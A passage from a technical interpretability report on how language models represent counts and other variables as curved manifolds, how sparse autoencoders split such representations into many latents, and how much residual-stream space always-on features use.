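The number helix in the arithmetic studies, by contrast, separates neighbouring numbers sharply but not numbers that are ten apart. This may be because a sum that is off by one is wrong, while a line break is often still correct when the character count is off by one or two.

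### Attempts to reproduce the result

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they have looked for the same structure in open models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters. They measured how often each model predicted a newline where one belonged, and fitted linear probes for the character count at every layer.

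| Model | Newlines predicted | Best $R^2$ for the count | Layer | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not given | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% (all sizes) | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
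| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

In every model family except GPT-2, the averages for the counts form a smooth, ordered curve. Size doesn't explain the exception, since the largest GPT-2 predicted 19.7% of the newlines, far fewer than the much smaller Pythia-410M. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matter more, because a model can learn to wrap lines only from text that contains wrapped lines.

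The results differ from those for Haiku in two ways. The count was easiest to read in layers 3 to 18, never in the first two. Three components captured nearly all of the variance, whereas six captured 95% in Haiku. The curve in the stronger models makes about one turn over the 150 characters of a line.

Part of this difference may come from the test. The lines used for the probes all had the same width, so the count and the remaining space always added up to 150. Either quantity can be computed from the other, so a good score in a later layer could reflect the remaining space rather than the count. The text in the Haiku study had many widths, which separates the two quantities.

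The probe scores are also a poor guide to how well a model predicts newlines. Pythia-160M has a slightly higher $R^2$ than Pythia-410M but predicts far fewer newlines. Gemma 3 4B has a low $R^2$, although its family predicts newlines well. Predicting newlines evidently requires more than storing a readable count.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) added interventions in Llama 3.1 8B. At a line width of 150, the model's first predicted newline was on average 7.6 characters from the correct place. Removing the three main components of the count at layer 5 raised this error to 22.5 characters, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. This is the best evidence that an open model uses such a curve.

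They also trained small additions to the model's early layers. The training only pulled the activations at layer 5 towards a chosen target shape and never rewarded correct newlines. Across widths up to 300 characters, the average error changed as follows.

| Training | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix in random dimensions | 10.6 |
| Evenly spaced line | 8.4 |
| Circle only | 8.2 |
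| Linear readout equal to the count | 7.9 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| Ordinary training on newlines | 4.6 |

The helix was the best target shape, but only slightly better than a plain linear readout, so most of the gain comes from making the count clearer rather than from the exact shape. When Todd and colleagues copied only the three helix coordinates from the trained model into the original, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Training had evidently also improved something outside those coordinates.

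The helix may describe only part of the curve. An ideal helix that turns once every 155 characters explained 69% of the variance in the three coordinates for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range extended to 300. The curve doesn't begin a second turn in those dimensions. The 155-character period is also close to the width of the sample lines, so it may reflect the sample as much as the model.

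Other tasks seem to rely on similar mechanisms. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B as it wrote sentences of an exact length. They found a set of components that compares the current position with the goal and estimates how much remains, using the same geometry as in the earlier work. The model also uses these components when it has to infer the goal from context. This extends the finding to another model and task, but it is not an independent check because two of the three researchers led the Haiku study. In Haiku, the row and column numbers of tables also lie on rippled curves.

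Recent models generally seem to have the low-dimensional curve, though its number of dimensions and its layer vary. In Llama 3.1 8B, there is also causal evidence for it. The evidence for the full mechanism, from the counting heads to the perpendicular arrangement at the end, comes mainly from one closed model.

### A continuous variable or a set of bins

The ten latents could mean that Haiku sorts counts into ten overlapping bins. Crosscoders of different sizes found latents with very similar ranges, which we would expect if the bins were part of the model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the ranges may instead be similar because every dictionary divides up the curve from the same fixed point, the start of the line.

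The shape of the curve favours a continuous variable over ten bins. The reconstruction from the ten latents has slight kinks near each latent's direction, where the model's own averages are smoother. If the model used ten bins, its averages should have kinks too. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 20 latents that vary most with the count peak at positions spread over almost the whole line, which also fits a continuous curve better than a small set of bins.

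The size of the noise supports the same reading. Probes trained to predict the exact character count from Haiku's activations are off by about five characters, so the activations for 42 and 43 overlap heavily. The activations for the days of the week, by contrast, form seven separate clusters once the effect of the preceding text is removed.

None of this rules out steps finer than the noise, and averaging many noisy activations could hide coarser ones. The sensitivity test that Gupta and colleagues used on the weekdays would be more direct. If the count is continuous, small changes along the curve should have an even effect on the early layers that follow, with no plateaus at the ten latents. Testing the final output would be less useful, because the decision to break a line has a threshold whether or not the count has steps.

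## How sparse dictionaries break up dense and curved representations

A simple way to estimate how many features a language model has is to train a large SAE on it and count the latents. The estimate is right only if latents and features match one to one. Ten latents cover the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a dense feature often has two latents, one for each sign. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) found 77 latents that respond to the names of months in an SAE for Mistral 7B. There are only twelve months, and they may count as a single feature if the model represents them in a circle.

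### Sums of points on manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues use a model close to the revised superposition hypothesis, in which each feature's value is a point on a curved set. They write an activation as

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} u_i , \qquad u_i \in \mathcal{M}_i ,$$

where $S$ is the small set of active features and $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the manifold of points that represent the values of feature $i$.

Here $d_i$ is the dimension of the flat subspace that contains the manifold, so it is two for a circle and three for a helix. An SAE builds activations by adding up fixed directions, so the number of latents it needs depends on $d_i$.

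Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that networks satisfy this model exactly. They use it because it allows precise definitions.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group of at most $d_i$ latents reconstructs every point on it to within a small error. Two latents with perpendicular directions can do this for a circle, with the cosine and sine of the angle as their activations. Latent activations can't be negative, so two latents are enough only if the circle lies far enough from the origin for both coordinates to stay positive. A circle centred on the origin can use four latents in two opposite pairs, with at most two active at any point.

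Shattering divides the manifold among latents that are rarely active together. For example, 24 latents could point at evenly spaced places on the circle, with only the nearest one active. Each would cover a 15° arc, with an error of 13% of the radius at the ends.

In dilution, many latents cover the manifold and several are active at each point. If each of the 24 latents were active over 90° of the circle, six would be active at each point, although two are enough to specify it. Bhalla and colleagues use "tiling" for both shattering and dilution.

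| Regime | Latents for the circle | Active at one point | Typical relation between latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 2, or 4 in opposite pairs | at most 2 | active together, except for opposites |
| Shattering | 24 | 1 | mutually exclusive |
| Dilution | 24 | 6 | neighbours active together, distant ones exclusive |

All three can reach a low error, so good reconstruction doesn't show which one an SAE has learned. But they require very different numbers of latents. With one active latent at a time, an SAE needs 315 latents to reduce the largest error to 1% of a circle's radius, while four latents in opposite pairs can reconstruct the circle exactly.

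Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. Let $b$ be the number of latents that an SAE can use at once for a feature with values at distance $t$ from the origin. If $b$ is smaller than $d_i$, the number of latents needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ is at least

$$C \left( \frac{t}{\varepsilon} \right)^{(d_i - b)/b} ,$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a six-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies this minimum by 32 if $b = 1$, by 4 if $b = 2$ and by 2 if $b = 3$. Once $b$ reaches $d_i$, a fixed set of $d_i$ directions is enough for any error, if their coefficients can be negative.

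The proof assumes that the feature's values fill a patch of the sphere in its subspace. The character-count curve bends through six dimensions but does not fill such a patch. For a curve, the number of latents needed with $b = 1$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, as on the circle.

### When a dictionary allows capture

Bhalla and colleagues give a condition under which capture follows from good reconstruction. Let $\mu$ be the largest inner product, ignoring its sign, between any two different directions in the dictionary. Suppose that $d_i$ of the directions span exactly the manifold's subspace, and that the SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold to within $\varepsilon$. If

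$$\mu < \frac{1}{2 d_i - 1} ,$$

then an ideal sparse decoder captures the manifold to within a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$. If the dictionary contains the right directions and nothing similar to them, no other small group of latents can reconstruct the same points accurately, so the decoder has to choose the same group each time.

The ideal decoder picks latents one at a time and refits the remainder after each choice. An SAE's encoder computes all its activations in a single pass and may choose worse latents, so the theorem describes what is possible with the dictionary, not necessarily what the SAE does.

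The condition on $\mu$ also rules out tiling. For a circle, $\mu$ must be below one third, but any three directions in a plane include two whose inner product is at least one half in absolute value. A third latent in the plane of the circle therefore breaks the condition, and so does an opposite pair.

Training may well add such latents. Many SAEs minimise half the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations. Consider a point at 45° on a circle of radius 1, with $\lambda = 0.1$. With two latents along the axes, the lowest possible loss is 0.131. Adding a third latent in the point's direction reduces the loss to 0.095, because one activation of about 1 incurs a smaller penalty than two of about 0.7.

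Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the same holds for any extra direction inside the subspace of a feature spread evenly over a sphere, if the penalty is not too large. Their proof assumes the best activations for each input, which a trained encoder may not be able to produce. The result also applies only to this penalty, so it doesn't cover TopK SAEs.

A small budget of active latents can still split features in a TopK SAE. In a synthetic test with 16-dimensional features, Dalili and Mahdavi counted the latents responsible for 90% of a feature's reconstruction. This count rose from 32 to 647 when they cut the total budget from 64 active latents to 32. For four-dimensional features, it stayed near 8. The counts of 32 and 8 are about twice the feature's dimension, as one would expect if each axis has a pair of opposite latents.

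### Known manifolds and Llama 3.1 8B

To see which regime training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. They placed each manifold in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and summed points from four manifolds to make each activation. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on these activations, varying the number of active latents from 3 to 25. For each manifold, they picked the few latents whose directions explained it best and measured how well those latents alone reconstructed its contribution.

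This score peaked at a budget of about four latents and fell on either side. With smaller budgets, unrelated manifolds shared latents, which is messier than dividing a circle into arcs. With larger budgets, the SAEs began to show dilution.

Even at the peak, the dictionary can't fully capture every manifold present. The manifolds need 2.6 dimensions on average, so four of them need about ten coordinates, far more than a budget of four provides. The space in this test is also large enough to hold all the manifolds without overlap. If a line segment takes one dimension, the 48 subspaces add up to 126 dimensions, just below the 128 available. They still overlap because they are placed at random.

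Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They examined the representations of days, years, colours, temperatures, ages and several other concepts. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold even when their number was well above the dimension of its subspace, which they interpret as dilution. For years, most SAEs had some latents that followed the last digit, and so activated every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

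Different latents responded most strongly to different days of the week. If the days are seven separate points, as Gupta and colleagues argue, seven latents would be the right number and the dictionary would not have broken anything up. The latents can be said to tile the underlying representation only if it is continuous.

When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs, the directions in the dictionaries matched only weakly, but the latents' activations on the points of one manifold matched closely. Two SAEs can therefore divide the same manifold among different latents and still preserve its shape.

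### Common manifolds or rare features

More latents should help an SAE find rarer features, unless the extra ones go to manifolds that it already covers. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. If feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

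$$\sum_i p_i\, L(n_i) , \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

For an on/off feature, the first latent provides nearly all of the gain and a second adds nothing. The best allocation therefore assigns one latent to each of the $N$ most common features, so the dictionary finds as many features as it has latents.

On a manifold, each additional latent may reduce the loss a little further. Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss falls as $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$ and that a feature's frequency falls with its rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the best allocation, one more latent must bring the same gain wherever it goes. The gain for feature $i$ is about $p_i\, \beta\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, so

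$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma} , \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta} .$$

The SAE reaches down the list until a feature's share falls to a single latent. If this happens at rank $D$, the SAE has found $D$ features, feature $i$ has $(D/i)^{\gamma}$ latents, and the total is

$$N = D^{\gamma} \sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma} .$$

When $\alpha < \beta$, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the sum grows in proportion to $D^{1-\gamma}$. This makes $N$ proportional to $D$, so doubling the latents doubles the features found. When $\beta < \alpha$, $\gamma$ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant. Then

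$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} ,$$

and the features found become a vanishing fraction of the latents. In this regime, refining a common manifold continues to bring more gain than starting on a rare one.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, an SAE with a million latents would learn about 7,500 features, and one with a hundred million would learn about 190,000. In both cases, a third of the latents would go to the most common feature. One such manifold is enough to greatly reduce the number of features learned. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on/off features. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, the SAE learned only 3 million features.

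#### Estimating the two exponents

To measure $\beta$, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on single artificial manifolds. On a circle, the loss kept falling slightly until the SAE had dozens of latents. On the surfaces of higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, and $\beta$ was about 0.05 for six to eight dimensions.

When the distance from the origin also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off at about $2 d_i$ latents, again the number for opposite pairs along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and call it probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause the problem in practice. For example, the radius of the weekday circle in GPT-2 varies with the strength of the representation.

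The encoder may explain the difference. A latent with a fixed threshold can activate on just a narrow arc if all points are equally far from the origin. If the distance varies, it activates on a wide arc of distant points and on none of the near ones. This would also explain why the SAEs stopped adding latents, even though Dalili and Mahdavi prove that more directions would help if the activations were ideal.

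$\alpha$ is harder to establish because nobody can observe the true frequencies. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by frequency and measured slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, which they read as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative and put the SAEs outside the problematic regime. Both readings assume that latents match features, which would not hold if tiling occurred. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, puts $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34.

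They also looked for direct signs of tiling. If many latents tile one low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring latents should have nearly parallel directions. In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the SAE they examined more closely, those neighbours were never active. This is evidence against fine tiling of circles and curves. The test is less sensitive in higher dimensions, because 10,000 directions spread over a seven-dimensional sphere would have nearest-neighbour cosine similarities of only about 0.9.

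Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because they don't know the true frequencies or the shapes of real manifolds. They also did not test rippled curves, such as the one for the character count.

### Grouping latents by their activity

If several latents cover one manifold, researchers can try to group them back together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, but this may miss latents that capture the same manifold and are at right angles to one another. Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents that tend to be active together.

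A plain correlation is a poor measure of this, because two latents can be active together merely because both respond to a third property, such as the topic. They therefore fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Each latent $j$ has a state $s_j$ of 1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and the probability of a whole pattern is

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big( \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i \Big) .$$

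The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each latent is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the dependence between two latents once the states of all the others are known. Captured manifolds should produce positive couplings, shattered ones should produce negative couplings, and diluted ones should produce a mixture. The method groups strongly coupled latents into communities, whatever the sign of the coupling, and then checks whether a few principal components explain each community's activity.

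Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and the probability that one latent is active given that another is separated the three groups most clearly, while similarity of direction failed to separate them. Applied to a whole SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. Another group tracked how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

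They describe this kind of search as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups. They think real SAEs are in the dilution regime, which also has the least orderly couplings.

A community of latents does not prove that there is a manifold either. Separate features would also have negative couplings if they exclude one another, as dog breeds do, and could have positive ones if they tend to occur together, like the months in the networks of Prieto and colleagues. Showing that the group represents one variable would still require interventions or tests of intermediate values.

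### Probing for a labelled variable

A different approach avoids SAEs and starts from a variable whose values researchers already know. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, assumes that an activation is the sum of a point $\phi(z)$, which depends on the variable $z$, and a part that depends on everything else. An ordinary linear probe predicts $z$ itself. The Manifold Probe searches for any smooth function of $z$ that a linear readout can predict:

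1. It fits a function $f_1(z)$ and a readout together, so that the readout predicts the function as accurately as possible.
2. It repeats this for $f_2$, $f_3$ and so on, requiring each new function to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
3. It finds the direction $u_k$ along which the activation changes with each function, which gives the manifold as $\phi(z) = \sum_k u_k f_k(z)$.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using 17,381 places in the United States and 29,503 songs, films and books with their release dates. The model's activations encoded several functions of the release date besides the year. Rotating the first five of these functions roughly separated the decades, and a similar rotation for places isolated many states.

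To test whether the model uses the curve for time, Modell added the curve's point for a target year to the activation on a work's title. This made the model more likely to answer with a year close to the target. The effect was largest at layers 8 and 14 and absent from layer 20 onwards. But Modell multiplied the fitted point by 100 before adding it, so the test is only weak evidence of how the model responds to points at their original scale.

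The probe finds one manifold for one labelled variable, and it may need tens of thousands of examples for a large model. It also assumes that the variable is independent of everything else in the activation. Release dates may violate this, since title styles and artist names change over time. The probe can measure how many dimensions a known variable takes up, but not how many variables there are.

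### Dictionaries made of subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi's method, SASA, changes the dictionary itself by replacing each single direction with a group of directions. For each token, it keeps the few groups that respond most strongly and sets the rest to zero. All coordinates inside an active group can vary freely and take either sign, so training doesn't push the SAE to give every arc of a circle its own latent. A penalty also shrinks unneeded directions within each group.

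An experiment on GPT-2 small compared 4,096 groups of six directions with ordinary SAEs of the same total size. Both used about 120 numbers to represent each token.

| Measure | SASA | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.6–99.7% |
| Cases in which a letter's main latents were silent and another took over | 8.7% | 21.4% at best |
| Accuracy in telling which member of a family is present | 86.2% | 68.9% at best |
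| Accuracy of written descriptions in predicting activity | 83.2% | 86.3–88.4% |

The third measure used ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours, and tested whether a single SASA group, or up to six ordinary latents, could identify the particular day or country. The score for written descriptions may be lower because each group covers a wider range of values, which is harder to describe in a sentence.

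In Mistral 7B, one group contained the months as a complete ring. Removing the group's subspace from the activation lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9% in prompts that called for one. This suggests that the group holds much of the information the model uses to predict months, but other parts of the activation also contribute.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tested three dictionaries of this type on artificial sums of known manifolds. A single group explained 93% to 97% of the variance in a manifold's contribution, close to the maximum of 99%, while a TopK SAE reached about 53%. In real models, most of the concepts they recovered had two to four dimensions. Those models process or generate images, so the evidence for language models comes mainly from Dalili and Mahdavi.

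Counting groups is not a reliable way to count features either. Eight SASA groups in Mistral responded to month names, so the months remained divided, while one group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied different regions of its six dimensions. Group size also matters. Reducing each group from six directions to two raised the share of a concept family's representation that other groups carried from 23.9% to 43.4%. The proof that one group captures one feature covers only an isolated feature, without superposition.

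### What a latent count measures

Researchers choose the number of latents before training, so dictionary size alone does not measure the number of features $m$. Counting only the latents that become active removes unused entries, but the count still depends on the SAE's size and budget. This count can be lower than $m$, because rare features may have no latent, or higher, because many latents can cover one variable.

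Training larger SAEs doesn't easily show whether latents represent separate on/off features or pieces of one manifold. Each new latent could represent another feature, if there are more features than latents, or a smaller piece of the same manifold. In both cases, the number of active latents keeps growing and the loss keeps falling.

To count features using latents, researchers have to group the latents and decide what counts as one feature. The 77 latents for months are about six times the number of features if each month is a feature, and 77 times the number if the circle is one feature. A latent count can still show how many directions a particular SAE uses at a given budget and error. The dimension of the space that a group of latents spans is probably more stable, since different SAEs preserve the same shapes but divide them up differently.

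## How much of the residual stream these representations use

Other features can overlap with a sparse feature's direction with little interference, so a sparse feature takes up only a small fraction of a dimension. An always-on feature interferes with overlapping features on every token, so a network may do better to give it dimensions that no other feature uses. The calculation below estimates when this is worthwhile. The estimate is original to this report and depends on the assumptions listed after it.

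### The cost of an always-on direction

Suppose that a layer of width $d$ holds many sparse features, about $k$ of which are active on any token, and $r$ always-on features. Every feature has a random direction of length 1, and the value of an active sparse feature has a mean square of 1. A linear readout of sparse feature $i$ along its own direction gives

$$w_i \cdot x + c = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + \sum_{l=1}^{r} (w_i \cdot u_l)\, g_l + c ,$$

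where $g_l$ is the value of always-on feature $l$ and $u_l$ is its direction.

The inner product of two random directions is zero on average, and its square averages $1/d$. Each active sparse feature therefore adds $1/d$ to the mean squared error, and $k$ of them add $k/d$. *Emergent phases of superposition* estimates this part of the error in the same way, but uses the smallest possible average squared inner product. With sixteen features per dimension, that is only 6% below the random value.

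An always-on feature adds its own mean square divided by $d$, but the constant $c$ cancels the effect of its average value, so only the variance of $g_l$ remains. If each always-on feature has variance $v$, the total error is

$$E_{\text{share}} = \frac{k + r v}{d} .$$

The constant makes little difference to the sparse part, because the average value of a sparse feature over all tokens is close to zero.

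A signal with exactly the same value everywhere has $v = 0$, so a linear readout loses no dimension to it, however strong it is. The signal does add to the activation's norm, though. If it is as long as the rest of the activation and at right angles to it, RMSNorm shrinks everything else by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Later weights can undo this shrinkage, because it affects a feature and its interference equally. However, the signal is no longer constant after normalization. If the rest of the activation becomes 20% longer, the normalized signal falls by about 9%, and a fixed $c$ can't fully correct for this.

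### Sharing or reserving

The network could instead reserve $r$ dimensions for the always-on features. The sparse features then have to fit into the remaining $d - r$ dimensions but receive no interference from the always-on ones:

$$E_{\text{reserve}} = \frac{k}{d - r} .$$

Reserving gives the lower error when $kd < (k + rv)(d - r)$, which simplifies to

$$v > \frac{k}{d - r} .$$

We can roughly estimate these quantities for Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Sun and colleagues found 21 dense alphabet latents in its last layer, which were a fifth of the dense latents there, so there were about 105 in total. Most dense latents come in opposite pairs, so $r$ is about 50. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran several public SAEs for this model and counted 38 to 121 active latents per token, so 100 is a reasonable guess for $k$.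 The threshold for $v$ is then $100/2254$, or about 0.044.

| Variance $v$ of each always-on feature | Error when sharing | Error when reserving | Variance of an always-on feature that a readout explains when sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0436 | 0.0444 | 19% |
| 0.044 | 0.0444 | 0.0444 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.0488 | 0.0444 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.0651 | 0.0444 | 94% |

Reserving fifty dimensions raises the error from the sparse features by 2%, whereas having the sparse features share dimensions with fifty always-on features of variance 1 raises it by 50%.

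The threshold $k/(d-r)$ is also the variance that the sparse features produce in each dimension available to them. An always-on feature is worth giving its own dimension if its variance is higher than this. At the threshold, a readout in the shared arrangement could explain only half of the feature's variance, as the last column of the table shows. So any always-on feature that a shared readout could recover well is worth giving its own dimension.

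An on/off feature with density $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. If it is as strong as the sparse features, it passes the threshold at densities between about 5% and 95%. The usual cut-off for dense latents, 10% of tokens, lies just inside this range.

The number of dimensions in a feature matters only if the network reserves those dimensions for it. A point on a circle of radius 1 is a vector of length 1, so it adds $1/d$ to the error, the same as a one-dimensional feature of strength 1. A weekday circle therefore interferes with other features no more than a single direction does. If an always-on feature has several dimensions, the threshold applies to the variance in each one, so a network could reserve the high-variance dimensions of a positional curve and let other features share the low-variance ones.

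The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The directions are random, and the features are independent. Training could arrange the directions so that features that often occur together interfere less.
- The readout uses the sparse feature's own direction. A probe at right angles to all the always-on directions would avoid their interference and have an error of about $k/(d-r)$ even in the shared arrangement. The sparse features lose the use of $r$ dimensions in either case.
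- No nonlinear step follows the readout. A ReLU could remove some of the small errors.
- The error covers only the sparse features. Reserving also removes interference from the readouts of the always-on features, which is a further reason to reserve.
- The number of active latents is close to the number of active features. If $k$ were 500, the threshold would rise to 0.22.

Measurements of token position fit the prediction that stronger dense signals are kept more separate. The positional component is large and nearly perpendicular to context in GPT-2, but small and less clearly separated in Llama 2. Song and Zhong also measured BERT, which is close to GPT-2, and BLOOM, which lies between GPT-2 and Llama 2, with a relative size of 0.3 and an overlap of 0.15. The pattern is only suggestive, because the models encode position in different ways and a weak component is harder to estimate, which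 could increase its measured overlap.

### Interference that lasts a whole document

A context feature's interference lasts for the whole document, which the average error doesn't show. The constant $c$ can't correct for this interference, because it differs between documents.

Suppose that 100 sparse features are active on each token of a document with 1,000 tokens. Ten are context features that remain active throughout, and the other 90 are a fresh random selection on each token. With $d = 2304$, the average interference over the document has a standard deviation of

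$$\sqrt{\frac{10}{2304}} \approx 0.066 \quad \text{from the context features, and} \quad \sqrt{\frac{90}{1000 \times 2304}} \approx 0.006 \quad \text{from the rest.}$$

The context features cause a tenth of the interference variance on a single token but 99% of the variance in the document average.

This matters little for a readout on one token, because the total interference on a single token has a standard deviation of 0.21. It matters more when an attention head averages over a long passage, or when researchers average activations over a turn or a chunk. For example, a feature with value 1 on 3% of the tokens raises its average readout by 0.03, which is almost five times the noise from the changing features but less than half the noise from the context features. A longer document would reduce the noise from the changing features but not the noise from the context features.

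The errors also affect the same features throughout a document. If the layer stores 36,864 features, sixteen per dimension, the readouts of about 100 features will be off by more than 0.2 on every token. In a document with different context features, the errors will affect a different set of about 100. A later layer could estimate the context features from many tokens and subtract their effect, but it would need a separate correction for each context.

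Real text lies between these two extremes because many features persist for a while without lasting the whole document. If the 90 changing features stayed active for 20 tokens at a time, their contribution to the document average would rise from 0.006 to 0.028. The choice of ten context features is only illustrative.

A context feature's persistence through a document is not enough reason to reserve a dimension for it. If one document in a hundred is in French, the French feature has a variance of about 0.01 over the corpus. This is well below the threshold, so letting the feature share dimensions with others gives a lower average error than reserving one for it.

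### Capacity per feature

A layer's geometry also gives a measure of how much space each feature receives. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2} ,$$

where the sum includes $j = i$. Shi and colleagues show that this equals the "feature dimensionality" of Elhage and colleagues. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Two features that share one dimension with opposite signs have 1/2 each, and five in a pentagon have 2/5 each. The capacities of all features add up to at most $d$. If 36,864 features spread as evenly as possible over 2,304 dimensions, each has a capacity of 1/16.

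This measure describes how a layer allocates its space, but it doesn't account for density. A constant signal counts as a full dimension if its direction is perpendicular to all other features, even though a readout could cancel it. An always-on feature that overlaps with thousands of others counts as a small fraction of a dimension, but it interferes with them on every token.

Scherlis and colleagues connect capacity to the distribution of feature values, using a small network that must compute a weighted sum of squared features with too few neurons. In the best solution, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3. Otherwise, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a value's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance, and it is high when large deviations are rare. The formula gives the following results for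 some simple distributions.

| Feature | Kurtosis | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|
| On/off, active on 1% of tokens | 98 | may share |
| On/off, active on 50% | 1 | whole dimension or none |
| On/off, active on 99% | 98 | may share |
| Always on, values spread evenly over a range | 1.8 | whole dimension or none |
| Always on, values normally distributed | 3 | whole dimension or none |

These results agree with the case of two features in one dimension, where nearly constant on/off features could share the dimension but graded always-on features gained nothing from sharing. However, all features in the quadratic model have the same distribution, so it doesn't cover the situation in a language model, where a few dense features exist among thousands of sparse ones.

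Reserving dimensions has little effect on the number of nearly perpendicular directions in the rest of the space. In the standard estimate, this number grows exponentially with $d\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest cosine allowed between two directions. Reserving 50 of 2,304 dimensions has about the same effect as reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.090 to 0.089. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimated $\varepsilon$ for dozens of models from the similarities between their token vectors, and most of the models with nearly perpendicular token vectors had values around 0.09 or less. Guha calls the method a heuristic, and the uncertainty in its estimates is far larger than the effect of reserving 50 dimensions. Guha also points out that input and output token vectors use the same supply of directions as features.

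### Where the variance lies

If Gemma reserved 50 dimensions for always-on features of variance 1, that 2% of its dimensions would hold a third of the variance. The variance in trained models appears to be much more concentrated. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. To see which tokens were responsible, they repeated the measurement without the first position and then without special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text.

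| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In the first three models, most of this variance comes from the massive activations on a few tokens. In Pythia and Qwen, the variance remains after both exclusions.

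Delisle and Tan also tested how much information the component carries. When they replaced its value in GPT-2 with the overall average, the loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73, but it stayed at 3.93 when they used the average for the same position. Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result, so these models need the component to be large at the start of the text but hardly need it to vary with the content. Qwen's loss rose from 2.58 to 4.44 even with the position average, so Qwen needs more than a fixed value for each position.

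Normalization also changes a component's share of the variance. In Pythia-160M, the first component holds 64% of the variance after the last layer but only 6% after the final normalization, which rescales the few very long vectors to the same length as the rest. Each layer takes normalized activations as input, so a signal's share of the variance in the raw residual stream can be much larger than its share of the next layer's input.

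*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) scaled every activation to the same length and found that 30 principal components still held 40% to 90% of the variance in six models with around 5,000 dimensions. But the measurement combined all layers of each model, so some of this variance reflects differences between layers.

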